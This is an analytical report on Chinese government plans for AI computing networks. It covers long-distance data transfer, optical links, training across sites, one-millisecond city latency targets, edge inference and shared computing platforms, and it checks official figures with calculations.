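Networks send data in small packets, and a router that runs out of memory discards the packets it can't hold. The receiver then has to detect the gap and report it to the sender. On the 1,500 km route, the sender may have sent another 750 MB by the time the report arrives.

When packets are lost, TCP, the ordinary internet protocol for reliable transfer, usually resends only the missing ones, but it also slows down and can take many round trips to recover its speed. AI clusters often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write straight into another's memory. Many RDMA devices resend the missing packet and everything after it.

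A 400 Gbps link has about 183,000 packets of 4 kilobytes in flight during one round trip. If *p* is the chance of losing a packet and *W* is the number in flight, the useful share of the link's capacity is roughly 1/(1 + *pW*). Losing one packet in a million leaves 85% of the capacity, while losing one in 100,000 leaves 35%, so a petabyte transfer that would take 5.6 hours at full capacity takes about 16. Inside one building, where a round trip might take 10 microseconds, the same loss rate would reduce the useful capacity by only about 0.1%.

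The guidelines list "lossless" wide-area networking for testing and early use. Such a network avoids discarding packets when it is congested, but it can't prevent loss when a cable is cut.

Within a data centre, a switch whose memory is filling up can avoid losing data by sending a pause signal to the machine upstream. Over 1,500 km, though, the signal takes 7.5 milliseconds to arrive, and data already in the fibre keeps coming for another 7.5. To hold what arrives in those 15 milliseconds, the switch needs 750 MB of free memory for each 400 Gbps link, more than many data-centre switches have for all their links together. Engineers can add memory, pace the senders so that queues rarely form, or reserve capacity before a transfer starts.

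MIIT's other proposals fit the last two approaches. 中国网 lists "task-based scheduling" among the technologies for testing, which would presumably let a customer book capacity for one large transfer instead of renting a line all year. *工业和信息化部* (证券时报, 2026) quotes a related passage on leased lines that operators can open quickly and adjust as needed. The ICT five-year plan adds research on load balancing for individual flows, because a few very large transfers can crowd onto one path while another is unused. MIIT's earlier plan for connecting computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*, called for new high-performance transport protocols by 2026.

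### Optical switches and links inside AI machines

The second special action supports the optical components for these networks and for the AI machines at either end.

An ordinary router turns incoming light into an electrical signal, reads the address on each packet and turns the signal back into light. An all-optical switch leaves out the conversions and steers a whole wavelength from one fibre to another. This saves electricity and a little time. But an optical switch can't read addresses, so it can't send two packets on the same wavelength to different places. It works best for heavy, steady traffic between two hubs, with electrical equipment at each end to gather the smaller flows. The backbone in Huawei's brochure combines optical and electrical switching, and the guidelines propose trials of such mixed networks.

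The processors in a supernode can be linked by copper or by light. Copper is cheap and dependable over a metre or two. Li Hu, who leads Baidu's network architecture group, says that copper keeps its advantage within a cabinet but that links between cabinets will become optical (quoted in 张 and 郑, 2026, *腾讯四季度部署NPO超节点，光互连迎来商业化窗口*). ByteDance's copper design holds 64 processor cards in a cabinet and can join only two cabinets, while its optical design connects 512 cards.

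Most optical modules plug into the front panel of a switch or server, so electrical signals must cross the circuit board to reach them and deteriorate on the way. Co-packaged optics removes nearly all of that path by putting the optical part in the same package as the chip. It offers the most capacity in the least space and uses the least energy, but it is hard to manufacture, and a fault in the optical part can mean scrapping an expensive chip. Near-packaged optics is a compromise that puts the optical part on the board beside the chip, so companies can buy it separately.

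MIIT names co-packaged optics, but Chinese companies have mostly started with near-packaged optics. In September 2026 Huawei announced a near-packaged supernode of up to 4,096 cards, and Alibaba Cloud launched a smaller machine a few days later. In *卡位超节点关键环节，曦智科技SNPO硅光芯片首次亮相云栖大会*, a promotional article for an optical-chip company, 杨 (2026) reports that 5,500 of Huawei's new optical engines replace 48,000 conventional modules. The numbers are at least consistent, since 5,500 engines at 7.2 Tbps and 48,000 modules at 0.8 Tbps both total between 38,000 and 40,000 Tbps. 杨 attributes the Chinese preference partly to limited access to advanced chip manufacturing, which makes co-packaging harder.

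As of July, Tencent planned its first near-packaged supernodes for the last quarter of 2026. An executive at the chip designer Biren told 张 and 郑 that such machines should reach large-scale use in 2028, the final year of the guidelines. Cost is one obstacle, because the cabinets need a lot of custom work. Another is that each cloud company has its own design, and Tencent has asked for a common standard. MIIT could probably help more with the standard than with the cost.

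### Training one model at several sites

Chinese researchers would like to train one AI model across distant data centres because a single site may lack enough chips or electricity. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that networked clusters could help offset local limits on computing power. The main difficulty is that long-distance lines carry far less data than the links within a computing cluster. The optical links in Huawei's supernode can carry more than a thousand times as much data as the 32 Tbps backbone line in its brochure.

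Whether training a model across distant data centres works depends on how engineers divide the training. Suppose two sites each hold a complete copy of a model with 100 billion parameters and train it on different examples. After each step they must combine their adjustments, which come to about 200 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sending that much takes 4 seconds at 400 Gbps. If the calculation for each step takes 10 seconds, the transfer makes the step 40% longer, unless the software can send and calculate at the same time.

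The sites could also exchange updates less often. Exchanging once every 100 steps would cut the added time to 0.4%, but the two copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges, which may make the final model worse. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight groups of processors that exchanged updates once every 500 steps. The models performed about as well as those trained with exchanges at every step.

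Dividing each layer of the model between the sites is much less practical, so layers are better divided within a supernode. A common method needs four exchanges per layer in every training step, or 400 for a model with 100 layers. Over 2,000 km, each exchange takes at least 10 milliseconds, which adds at least 4 seconds of waiting to each step, whatever the link's bandwidth.

The most striking Chinese result is difficult to assess. Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network* reports that the Future Network Test Facility, which went into operation on 3 December 2025, spans 2,000 km and reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl, which sells data-centre services, qualifies the claim with "if accurate". It does not give the model size, the number of chips or how often the machines exchanged data. An efficiency of 98% would be very good if they did so at every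 step, but unremarkable if they did so rarely. The 2,000 km may also be the extent of the whole network rather than the distance between the machines that shared the work.

Intelligent CIO APAC, apparently writing about the same facility, describes a data transfer that took 1.6 hours and would have taken "hundreds of days" over ordinary internet connections. If that means at least 200 days, the new link was at least 3,000 times as fast. If the new link ran at 100 Gbps, the ordinary connection would have run at about 33 megabits per second at most, which is slower than a typical Chinese home broadband line. A research institute with that much data would normally have a faster connection, so the comparison exaggerates the facility's advantage.

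An American test over a much shorter distance is documented in more detail. WhiteFiber linked two data centres 83 km apart at 111 Tbps, with a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, of which propagation accounts for 0.83 milliseconds. The link served a single pair of sites and had more than three times the capacity of the Chinese backbone line. WhiteFiber was testing a product it planned to sell.

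According to CCTV, Chongqing sends data 2,000 km to Xinjiang, where data centres use wind and solar power to train models, and then brings the results back for use in industry. Because the training happens in one place, the processors exchange their intermediate results locally, and the long-distance network only has to carry the data in and the finished model out.

### What can move west

Training at a single site is the workload best suited to a distant data centre. The text for a large language model might amount to 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or about 60 terabytes, which a full 400 Gbps wavelength can deliver in 20 minutes. Video can take much longer to send. CCTV's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026) reports that a new centre in Qingyang, Gansu, with more than 12,000 racks, will cut the wait for a new version of a self-driving model from months to hours. If each version needed a petabyte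 of new video from eastern roads, the transfer alone would take up 5.6 hours of that wait at the same rate.

| Work | Main constraint | Can it move west? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model at one site | Moving the data there first | Yes |
| Backups, video conversion, overnight analysis | Cost of network capacity | Yes |
| Chatbots, writing and coding | Time the model takes to answer | Usually |
| Agents that make many short requests in turn | Round trips that add up | Often |
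| Live control of machines, fast financial trading | Every single round trip | No |

中华网's article assigns real-time inference (running a trained model while someone waits) to the eastern hubs. That is too broad, because a chatbot commonly takes half a second or more to begin its answer, and few users would notice another 15 milliseconds. An agent that made 200 requests one after another would take 3 seconds longer, which matters little in a task of several minutes. The Qingyang centre is intended for inference as well as training, so its builders also seem to think that some inference can run outside the eastern hubs.

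According to China Policy, Pan Helin, the economist on MIIT's expert committee, argues that better networks could let applications in eastern China use computing power in the west in real time. This is already realistic for chatbots on an uncongested link, and the upgrades would mainly add capacity. The delay is too long for machine control, because a conveyor belt moving at 2 metres a second carries a part 3 centimetres during a 15-millisecond round trip, enough for a robot arm to miss it. Data centres in Zhangjiakou, which CCTV says are within 2 milliseconds of their Beijing customers one way, could handle some of this work, but the rest needs computing power in the city or the factory.

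## One-millisecond access to computing in cities

MIIT's most concrete target for 2028 is at least 75% coverage for "one-millisecond zones", the parts of a city where users can reach computing power within one millisecond. The sentence setting the target doesn't specify how to measure the delay, but MIIT had already used the idea in a campaign for "millisecond computing" in cities (城域“毫秒用算”专项行动), which became public in autumn 2025.

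### The delay MIIT measures

Lin (2025), in *Superfast Computing Planned for Urban AI*, reports that the campaign sets two latency requirements. Data must travel one way between medium-sized or larger computing centres in the same metropolitan area in under a millisecond, counting only the optical layer. At least 70% of urban areas must also have a delay of one millisecond between access points and computing centres. An access point is typically a room where an operator gathers the fibre lines of a neighbourhood or business park.

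The 75% target almost certainly continues the 70% target from a campaign with goals for 2027. If so, MIIT has raised the target by only five percentage points.

Lin specifies a one-way delay only for links between computing centres, but local officials seem to apply it to users as well. Chongqing's communications administration inspected a line from a medical research laboratory to a computing centre in July 2026. It reported a one-way delay of less than a millisecond as one of the campaign's results, according to 中华网's *重庆市通信管理局组织开展城域“毫秒用算”专项行动调研* (2026). 华龙网 (2026), a Chongqing news site, reports 1 millisecond in the main city and 3 milliseconds across the whole municipality. The 3-millisecond figure makes sense only as a one-way delay, because Wushan county is about 360 km from central Chongqing in a straight line and light in fibre takes at least 3.6 milliseconds to travel there and back.

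A popular explanation from Jiangsu province, *Jiangsu initiates urban "millisecond calculation" action* (2025), instead describes a round trip, in which a command reaches the city's data centre and the user receives feedback within 1 to 10 milliseconds. This looks like a simplification for general readers, so one-way delay remains the better reading.

The Chinese wording leaves open what the 75% is a share of, and English reports interpret it differently. Yicai Global (2026) writes of 75% of China's metropolitan areas, which could mean three cities in four. Lin's "urban areas" could mean land within each city, while Global Times refers to the coverage of city-level computing networks. The campaign measures delay from access points, so the share of access points that pass would be easiest for an operator to count, but MIIT may count something else.

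A city's coverage could differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by population or by area. If 80% of residents live on 20% of the land, and only that land is within the zone, coverage would be 80% by population and 20% by area. Publicity for Hangzhou's network has used population, with a figure of 20 million people inside the zone. Hangzhou has fewer than 13 million residents, so that figure must include neighbouring cities.

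MIIT hasn't published a national baseline with the target either. In December 2023, the state planning commission, MIIT and three other bodies set an earlier goal for networks with delays of 1 millisecond within cities, 5 within regions and 20 between national hubs to take initial shape in demonstration areas by the end of 2025. *算得快更要用得好* (环球网, 2025) reports industry figures for June 2025 that match all three numbers. But the 1-millisecond figure was for delays between computing centres, so it doesn't show how many customers could reach one in that time.

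Some provinces are well advanced. Jiangsu had "basically" achieved latency of 1 millisecond within its cities and 3 within the province by July 2026, an official told 吴 (2026), in *看1ms城市算网如何实现“毫秒用算”*. Zhejiang still lists both figures, plus 5 milliseconds across the Yangtze River Delta, among its aims for the next five years, according to 诸 (2026), in *杭州打造6G第一城、城市网络延时低至1毫秒*. Both provinces are rich, so the campaign's national success will depend more on places like Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi that 张 and 徐 (2026) name as one of the first pilot cities.

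### How far a signal travels in a millisecond

At the speed of light in fibre, a one-millisecond limit allows about 200 km of cable one way, or 100 km if it applies to a round trip. The table assumes that cables are 1.4 times as long as the straight-line distance and shows the effect of 0.2 milliseconds of equipment delay.

| What the millisecond includes | Longest cable | Straight-line distance | Area within reach |
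|---|---|---|---|
| One way, fibre only | 200 km | 143 km | 64,000 km² |
| One way, with equipment | 160 km | 114 km | 41,000 km² |
| Round trip, fibre only | 100 km | 71 km | 16,000 km² |
| Round trip, with equipment | 80 km | 57 km | 10,000 km² |

The municipality of Beijing, including its mountains, has an area of about 16,400 km². One well-placed data centre could therefore serve almost any built-up area in China within a millisecond, even on the strictest of these interpretations. For example, China Mobile's Mashan data centre in Wuxi is within about 50 km of the centres of Suzhou and Changzhou. The company told 吴 that its one-millisecond zone covers all three cities.

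A neighbourhood therefore usually falls outside the zone because its traffic detours through another city or passes through too many routers, as on the backbone, and seldom because of distance. In *“1ms城市算网”能做什么?*, Guo Liang of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, describes the concept mainly as direct links between a city's computing centres, with fewer intermediate stops. Guo also includes edge nodes with 100 Gbps connections, which would serve computing centres and users within about a kilometre.

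The measurement also leaves out the last stretch to the customer, which can be the slowest part. On an ordinary shared fibre line, a customer's equipment must wait its turn to send data, often for about a millisecond. A public 5G network commonly adds 10 milliseconds or more to a round trip. Operators can therefore meet the one-millisecond target even though phone users inside the zone will wait longer than that for an answer.

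### Running models at the edge

Edge inference shortens this path further by running a trained model on or beside the network equipment nearest the customer. MIIT's development department lists transport, drones, manufacturing and entertainment as uses. Operators have several places to put the processors:

- **5G equipment.** A gateway inside a factory can pass data from the base station straight to a server on the site, so that the data never crosses the city. Operators can also add processors to the base station itself.
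- **Optical equipment.** The operator's end of a neighbourhood's fibre lines can hold a small server, as can the box at the customer's end.
- **IP equipment.** A router at the entrance to a business park can carry a computing card and run a model on data passing through it.

Each edge site has less space and power than a conventional data centre. A glossary on the Beijing government's website defines an edge data centre as one with no more than 100 standard racks, close to its users. At the usual Chinese standard of 2.5 kilowatts per rack, 100 racks have 250 kilowatts, enough for about 25 servers with eight powerful AI processors each. Most edge sites are much smaller, and a base station may have room for only one AI processor card.

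This limits the models they can run. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 3.5 GB, which fits on a modest card. To write each token, the card must read nearly all of that from memory. At 200 GB per second, that takes 17.5 milliseconds, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 3.5 seconds. A large data centre could run a better model at 100 tokens per second and finish in 2 seconds, plus perhaps half a second before the first token. Moving a language model to the edge can therefore make it less capable and slower, even though the data travels a shorter distance.

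Small vision models suit the edge better. A model that detects scratches on metal doesn't have to generate text, and can often check an image in 10 or 20 milliseconds. Running it at the edge also keeps images of the production line on site, which some manufacturers will value more than the speed.

The white paper *面向5G-A与AI融合驱动的算网智一体化解决方案白皮书* (2025), from China Mobile's think tank (中移智库), assigns inspection and other real-time jobs to the edge. Regional sites train models on local data, while central sites train the largest models and distribute the finished models. Any function that must survive a network failure should stay on the device. For example, a delivery robot can get data from an edge server about traffic around the corner, but it needs its own software to brake for a child.

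### More capacity for sending

Operators built home broadband and mobile networks mainly for downloading. Cameras and robots mostly upload, because they send a lot of video and receive short instructions. AI agents add to upload traffic when they send documents, screenshots or recordings for a model to examine. MIIT wants fibre access lines to have more uplink capacity and 5G-Advanced networks to support high uplink speeds.

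For many users, a faster connection will save far more time than a shorter route to a data centre. A 2 MB photograph takes 320 milliseconds to send at 50 megabits per second (Mbps), but only 16 milliseconds at 1,000 Mbps. The difference of 304 milliseconds is more than moving a data centre within a city could save.

In *深圳市极速宽带先锋城市2025年行动计划*, Shenzhen planned to pilot faster fibre lines in more than 1,000 schools, hospitals, buildings and residential communities, with at least 5,000 Mbps for downloads and 1,000 Mbps for uploads. A factory with 100 cameras sending video at 15 Mbps each would need 1,500 Mbps of upload capacity, more than the minimum for one of these lines.

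Mobile uplink is harder to improve. A phone or robot transmits with much less power than a base station, and where uploads and downloads share a frequency, Chinese 5G networks mostly give downloads more of the time slots. High-uplink 5G-Advanced adds frequencies for uploads or changes how the time slots are divided. *工信部明确，启动新一批“5G+工业互联网”融合应用城市试点* (祝, 2026) reports that by November 2026 every Chinese city had some 5G-Advanced service and more than 35 million people used it. Those figures give little indication of coverage within a city. Zhejiang, one of the richest provinces, plans to have 90,000 5G-Advanced base stations by 2030, compared with 360,000 for 5G.

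### Lines that operators can open quickly

Companies that need a steady connection usually rent a dedicated line. According to 第一财经 (2026), the guidelines list three main types. A line on the optical transport network (OTN) reserves a fixed channel, so its delay hardly varies, and it suits banks and hospitals. A line on a passive optical network (PON) shares neighbourhood fibre with other customers and costs less, so it is more realistic for a small workshop. An IP line sends packets through routers, so an operator can change its capacity easily, but congestion affects it more.

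Operators can open lines as quickly as MIIT wants only if the building already has fibre and suitable equipment, in which case they can do most of the work in software. Otherwise, someone has to dig or find space in an existing duct, which can take weeks. The campaign therefore calls for optical transport equipment to be installed at access points and in industrial parks before customers order a line. According to Lin, the campaign also calls on local authorities to provide duct space, money and supportive policies.

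Operators that install equipment in advance risk that customers won't come. That risk is worth taking in a dense business district, but much less so in a small town where three firms might want a line.

### Driving, medicine and factory control

Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that wider one-millisecond coverage could speed up the adoption of autonomous driving, remote healthcare and industrial digitalisation, but he gave no measurements. For most of these uses, other delays matter more than the last millisecond of network latency.

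A car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 cm in a millisecond. 3GPP's requirements for remote driving allow 5 milliseconds between the vehicle and the server, which is difficult to achieve on a public network. When a person takes over remotely, human reaction time adds several hundred milliseconds, and compressing and displaying the video adds tens of milliseconds more.

Zelos (九识), a Suzhou company with more than 30,000 driverless delivery vehicles in over 300 cities, told 吴 that remote intervention in extreme cases requires millisecond-level delays. Most of those cities are too far from Suzhou for a one-millisecond link. Chengdu is at least 1,600 km away, so the fibre alone would add a one-way delay of at least 8 milliseconds. The vehicles evidently drive safely enough without such a link. China Mobile's network and computing centres probably help Zelos more with other work, such as training driving models,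 dispatching vehicles and storing their data. If every vehicle sent 10 Mbps at once, the total would be 300 Gbps, so the company has good reason to want capacity.

In 2014, Song Xu and colleagues tested how much delay surgeons could tolerate on a robotic-surgery simulator. They judged delays of up to 200 milliseconds ideal and 300 still suitable, but performance became very poor at 800 and above. A surgeon would not notice a reduction from 10 milliseconds to 1. The patients who most need remote surgery also tend to live far from the big hospitals, often outside the one-millisecond zone of the hospital's city.

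Sending medical images quickly requires high bandwidth. A 500 MB scan takes 40 seconds to send at 100 Mbps and 4 seconds at 1,000 Mbps. The Chongqing laboratory with the one-millisecond line uses it to train pathology models, analyse biological data and simulate drug molecules. None of these jobs requires one-millisecond latency, but all benefit from a fast, reliable line.

**Factory control** has the strictest requirements. 中移智库 says it needs end-to-end latency below 1 millisecond and 99.999% reliability, and concedes that better networks alone can't provide this. In the tightest control loops, a machine reports its position and receives a new command every 0.5 to 2 milliseconds. The round trip to a data centre one millisecond away would take 2 milliseconds, before any calculation, so the controller for such a machine has to stay in the factory.

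The one-millisecond target is better suited to linking data centres. A bank may keep copies of its accounts at two sites and wait for both to record a payment before confirming it, so that it loses no confirmed payment if one site burns down. At one millisecond each way, this adds about 2 milliseconds to each payment, which customers won't notice. At 20 milliseconds each way, a busy database that must make many such updates in sequence would slow down badly.

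### Results and costs of edge trials

The best-documented Chinese trial, which 中移智库 (China Mobile's think tank) describes in the white paper, took place at Hengtong Optic-Electric, a cable maker in Suzhou. China Mobile installed a single machine combining a small 5G core network, computing power and AI software. The operator then carried signals for the factory's programmable controllers over 5G and sent every packet twice by different paths, so the receiver could use whichever copy arrived first. The delay fell from 60 milliseconds to under 20, its variation fell by more than 80%, and no packets were lost.

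China Mobile concludes that this meets the demands of high-end manufacturing, but 20 milliseconds is 20 times the limit the same white paper gives for industrial control. It is good enough for self-driving carts, for which the white paper uses 20 milliseconds as an example, and for controllers that exchange occasional instructions. Hengtong may gain more from flexibility, since rewiring a production line for a new product takes two to three weeks on average. The improvement also came from the network inside the factory, so it can't be used to judge the value of a city-wide zone.

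A second trial, at an unnamed factory in Wuxi, used four AI chips with a combined capacity of 560 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its software diagnosed faults in the factory's private 5G network in minutes instead of days, inspected the network in seconds instead of hours, and answered more than 90% of technical questions correctly. Most of the time saved came from letting the factory's own staff find faults without waiting for the operator's specialists, which a server in another city could have done nearly as well.

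Neither account gives the cost of the equipment or how much of the time it was in use. The use rate matters a great deal at the edge, because a processor in one factory may sit idle at night, while a central data centre can fill its idle hours with other customers' work. A server that cost 1 million yuan and lasted five years would cost about 23 yuan an hour, whether or not anyone used it. Each hour of use would cost 29 yuan if the server worked 80% of the time, but 228 yuan if it worked 10% of the time.

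Electricity adds to the difference. The Beijing glossary allows new edge data centres to use up to 1.5 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computing equipment, and most of the extra goes to cooling. MIIT's ICT five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, aims for less than 1.2 units at new large facilities by 2030. An edge site at its limit would therefore need at least 25% more electricity than a large facility that meets the target to do the same computing.

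Official utilisation figures may not reveal idle processors. The glossary defines a data centre's utilisation as the share of its racks in use, so a data centre full of idle servers counts as fully used. Public spending is also hard to trace. 张 and 徐 report that Jiujiang has a 2 billion yuan industrial fund and has paid out 1.085 billion, with priority for electricity and computing infrastructure, but they don't give the share that went to the city's one-millisecond network.

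Factories are nonetheless buying the connections that edge computing needs. 祝 counts 27,000 private industrial 5G networks, and MIIT and seven other bodies want 50,000 by 2030. The count doesn't distinguish networks that run AI models from those that only connect machines.

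## Building and sharing computing power

The guidelines call for a national system of computing services that would make it routine for companies to share computing power. For example, if a factory uses an AI processor only by day, other companies could use it at night, as long as they can find it and their software runs on it. MIIT began working toward this system in May 2025 with *算力互联互通行动计划*, a plan to connect "public" computing resources, which seems to mean any capacity open to outside customers, whoever owns it. The plan aims to establish common standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, and to connect public capacity across the country by 2028.

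### Hubs, regional centres and the edge

MIIT's development department divides data centres into three tiers.

| Tier | Suitable work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| National hub | Training large models; long calculations with no urgent deadline | Often far from customers |
| Region | Adapting models to local industries; answering requests from the province | Smaller clusters, often with dearer power |
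| Edge | Quick decisions on local data | Little space, and long idle periods |

The ICT five-year plan calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 AI cards (circuit boards with an AI processor) or more. Global Times counted 42 clusters at the 10,000-card scale in May 2026. If each card draws 1 kilowatt, a 100,000-card cluster needs 100 megawatts before cooling. Few cities can spare that much power at one site, so the hubs are the natural place for most clusters of that size.

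*重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan from Chongqing's city government, is an example of the regional tier. By 2027 the city wants 100 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power that it can schedule and more than 10,000 companies using computing services. Some of the machines will be in Xinjiang, under a partnership between the two regions. Chongqing also belongs to a national hub, so the tiers are better understood as a division of work than as separate geographic areas.

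A job can also move between tiers. If a regional centre is full, it could pass an overnight calculation to a hub, but only if the two share a way of describing the job and paying for it.

### One job on a shared platform

Suppose a car-parts maker in Wuhan wants to adapt a vision model to its own products, using 10 terabytes of photographs and 64 AI accelerator cards for 48 hours. *智能算力服务研究报告(2026年)*, from 中国信通院, a research institute under MIIT, describes the technology that would handle such a job.

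Data centres register their capacity before customers arrive. The interconnection plan gives each pool of machines a code that identifies its owner, industry, location, type and specification. The institute compares this code to a web address because software can use it to find a resource anywhere on the network. A gateway at the data centre supplies information that changes by the minute, such as how many cards are free.

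The company then states what it needs and the platform looks for a match. Hubei's platform can prioritise cost, duration, security, network delay or renewable electricity. To take an invented example, if a centre in Wuhan charged 12 yuan for an hour's use of one card and a centre in Guizhou charged 8, the job's 3,072 card-hours would cost 12,288 yuan less in Guizhou. Price gaps like this are the main reason to use such a platform.

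The photographs then have to reach Guizhou, which takes 22 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 13 minutes at 100. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas (九章云极), says in China Securities Journal's *算力网建设序幕拉开* (2026) that a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing costs 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, down from perhaps more than a million two years ago. That is still far too much for one job, so small customers need lines they can book by the hour.

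The platform reserves the 64 cards and loads the company's software, usually in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs. The software saves its progress at intervals so it can resume if a card fails.

Platforms usually bill by the card-hour, but they can also charge for each finished task or for each token a model reads or writes. DataCanvas has its own unit, modelled on the kilowatt-hour, which provides 312 trillion calculations per second for one hour and costs 18 yuan. That speed matches the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Fang says that small companies with irregular demand spent about 2 million yuan in a year this way, while a conventional lease would have started at tens of millions. At the list price, 2 million yuan pays for about 13 A100s running all year.

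### The same job on a different chip

The match with Guizhou may fail if the company wrote its software for Nvidia chips and the centre uses Huawei's Ascend. AI programmers mostly work in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each calculation to a library written for the chip. Nvidia's library system is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN. Packaging the software in a container doesn't solve the problem, because the container would include CUDA rather than CANN.

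PyTorch has an adapter for Ascend, so a common model may need only small changes. Less common software may need a routine that the new library lacks, in which case the job may stop or run very slowly on the server's ordinary processor. If the new cards have less memory, the company may have to divide the model differently. Small differences in rounding can also change the result of training, so the company has to test the finished model again. Two weeks of an engineer's time could easily cost more than the 12,288 yuan saved.

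Xia Lixue told China Securities Journal that Chinese computing centres use more than ten types of AI chip, with different software, compilers and communication protocols. Xia's company, Infinigence (无问芯穹), sells software for mixed chips, so it benefits from these differences, but the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信通院) also describes the cost of rewriting code as huge.

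Using different chips in one training run is harder still. Suppose half the cards finish their share of a step in 1 second and the other half take 1.5 seconds. The faster cards are idle for a third of each step. Giving them 60% of the work would let both groups finish in 1.2 seconds, but engineers must work out the split for every combination of chips. Cards from different makers also can't normally use each other's fast links, so they exchange data over the slower general network.

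The interconnection plan nonetheless calls for training on mixed clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 cards. MIIT's *Organizing and Launching the Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* invites companies and institutes to apply for subsidies to develop 22 computing technologies by 2026. One is a platform that hides hardware differences behind a single programming interface. The platform should train a model stably on 10,000 cards for at least 30 days and spend at least 95% of that time on useful training. This goal is unusually testable for Chinese industrial policy, although a developer could meet it with a platform that supports only a few kinds of chip.

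A shared platform can avoid most of these failures by offering each customer only chips that already run its software. This is sensible, but it splits the national pool into several smaller ones, and spare capacity in one can't relieve a shortage in another.

### What the platforms have connected so far

By April 2026 the national platform had brought together more than 100 EFLOPS under the common identifiers, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信通院). That was a little over 5% of the national total. The share is small for a system with major goals due in 2026, even though the plan excludes capacity that companies keep for themselves.

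Regional computing platforms vary widely. Shenzhen's platform draws on more than 130 computing pools across the country, with over 17 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power, and one local start-up used it to train a model in Guizhou. Shanghai's science and technology commission (上海市科委) reports that the city has set up a common identifier system and a platform for the Yangtze River Delta. In Sichuan, China Mobile has connected 0.54 EFLOPS and lists more than 20 products, but the institute mentions only about ten customers ordering online.

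The number of platforms is also a problem. An earlier report from the same institute, *算力互联网体系架构研究报告(2025年)*, describes Chinese computing networks as "strips" that each serve one industry and "blocks" that each serve one region. A city that builds its own platform has some reason to send customers to local data centres first, even when a cheaper one is available elsewhere.

The largest users may not need a platform. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data-centre capacity, nearly all of it rented. Its Doubao models processed over 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, when the official national total was 140 trillion a day. If the two figures use the same definition, which they may not, ByteDance accounts for most of the country's demand for model output, and it has its own scheduling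 software.

### Models and agents as cloud services

The guidelines also encourage cloud companies to offer model-as-a service, in which they sell access to finished models. The customer sends a question or a photograph and pays for the answer, and the provider chooses which chips run the model.

This approach avoids much of the compatibility problem. A provider that adapts ten popular models to ten kinds of chip has a hundred combinations to test, which is a lot of work but far less than adapting every customer's own software. The approach also makes better use of each chip. Suppose a model takes up 100 GB and the cards holding it can read 4,000 GB per second. They need 25 milliseconds to read the whole model once, and each reading can produce one token for every customer being served. One customer gets 40 tokens per second, but 50 customers together can get nearly 2,000 from the same cards.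 A company that rents the cards for itself rarely has enough requests to use them this fully.

China's three main operators have started selling token packages to individuals and companies, according to CCTV's *从“建算力”到“织算网”* (2026). The packages resemble mobile data plans, but tokens are harder to budget for. A gigabyte of data costs an operator about the same whatever it contains, while a token from a large model may cost many times as much as one from a small model.

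MIIT also wants AI agents to run in the cloud. An agent that prepares a monthly sales report might open 20 files, query a model 40 times and run several short programs. Only the queries need an AI chip. The rest uses ordinary processors and storage, and the cloud provider has to keep the agent's notes and files between steps. If the agent held an AI chip throughout, the chip would be idle for much of the job, so the provider needs to let other customers use it between queries. The customer may not know the price beforehand, since an agent that makes a mistake and tries again uses more tokens.

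The third special action builds on these services. For the Wuhan company, a platform that combines computing power, data, models and applications would replace most of the steps above. The company would upload its photographs, choose a model, test it on recordings from the production line and pay for each part inspected, without needing to know which chip ran the model.

However, such a platform also makes it harder for the company to switch operators. If its photographs, adapted model and inspection software are all with one operator, a cheaper offer from another is of little use unless the company can move all three. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology criticizes Nvidia for this kind of lock-in, because its computing marketplace ties developers to CUDA. Chinese platforms could do the same to their customers, which would defeat some of the purpose of the interconnection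 plan. MIIT's development department proposes a grading system for AI computing services, and it would be useful to include how easily customers can switch.

### What the capacity figures count

| Date | Intelligent computing power | Stated precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | None | ICT five-year plan |
| End of March 2026, published by MIIT in June | 1,882 EFLOPS | 16-bit (FP16) | MIIT's development department |
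| September 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | None | 新华网 |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 EFLOPS | None | ICT five-year plan |

Reaching the 2030 target would take growth of about 44% a year from 2025. Recent growth has been much faster, with capacity in March 2026 at 2.5 times its level a year earlier, according to China Securities Journal. The guidelines have no capacity target of their own. At 44% a year, China would have about 4,700 EFLOPS at the end of 2028.

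The 2030 target doesn't specify a numerical precision, which could change how much hardware it requires. Huawei's new machine with 1,024 Ascend 950 cards delivers 1 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision and 2 EFLOPS at 4-bit, according to *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026). At 16-bit precision it would probably deliver about half an EFLOPS. Adding the 8,210 EFLOPS that the plan requires between 2025 and 2030 would take nearly 17 million of these cards at 16-bit precision, but only about 8.4 million at 8-bit. The 2025 figure fits the 16-bit series, so the target probably uses 16-bit too, but a later change in the method of measurement could make it far easier to reach.

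China has changed how it measures computing power before. 环球网's *互联互通推动算力随需获取* (2025) gives 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, whereas the growth rate in China Securities Journal implies about 750 EFLOPS for March 2025. Capacity can't have grown eightfold in three months. The 90 EFLOPS figure probably uses 32-bit precision.

The totals also measure only peak speed, so they don't reflect how the cards are connected or how fast their memory is. Ten thousand cards in one building, with fast links between them, can train a large model. The same cards spread over 100 sites add just as much to the national total but are suitable only for smaller jobs.

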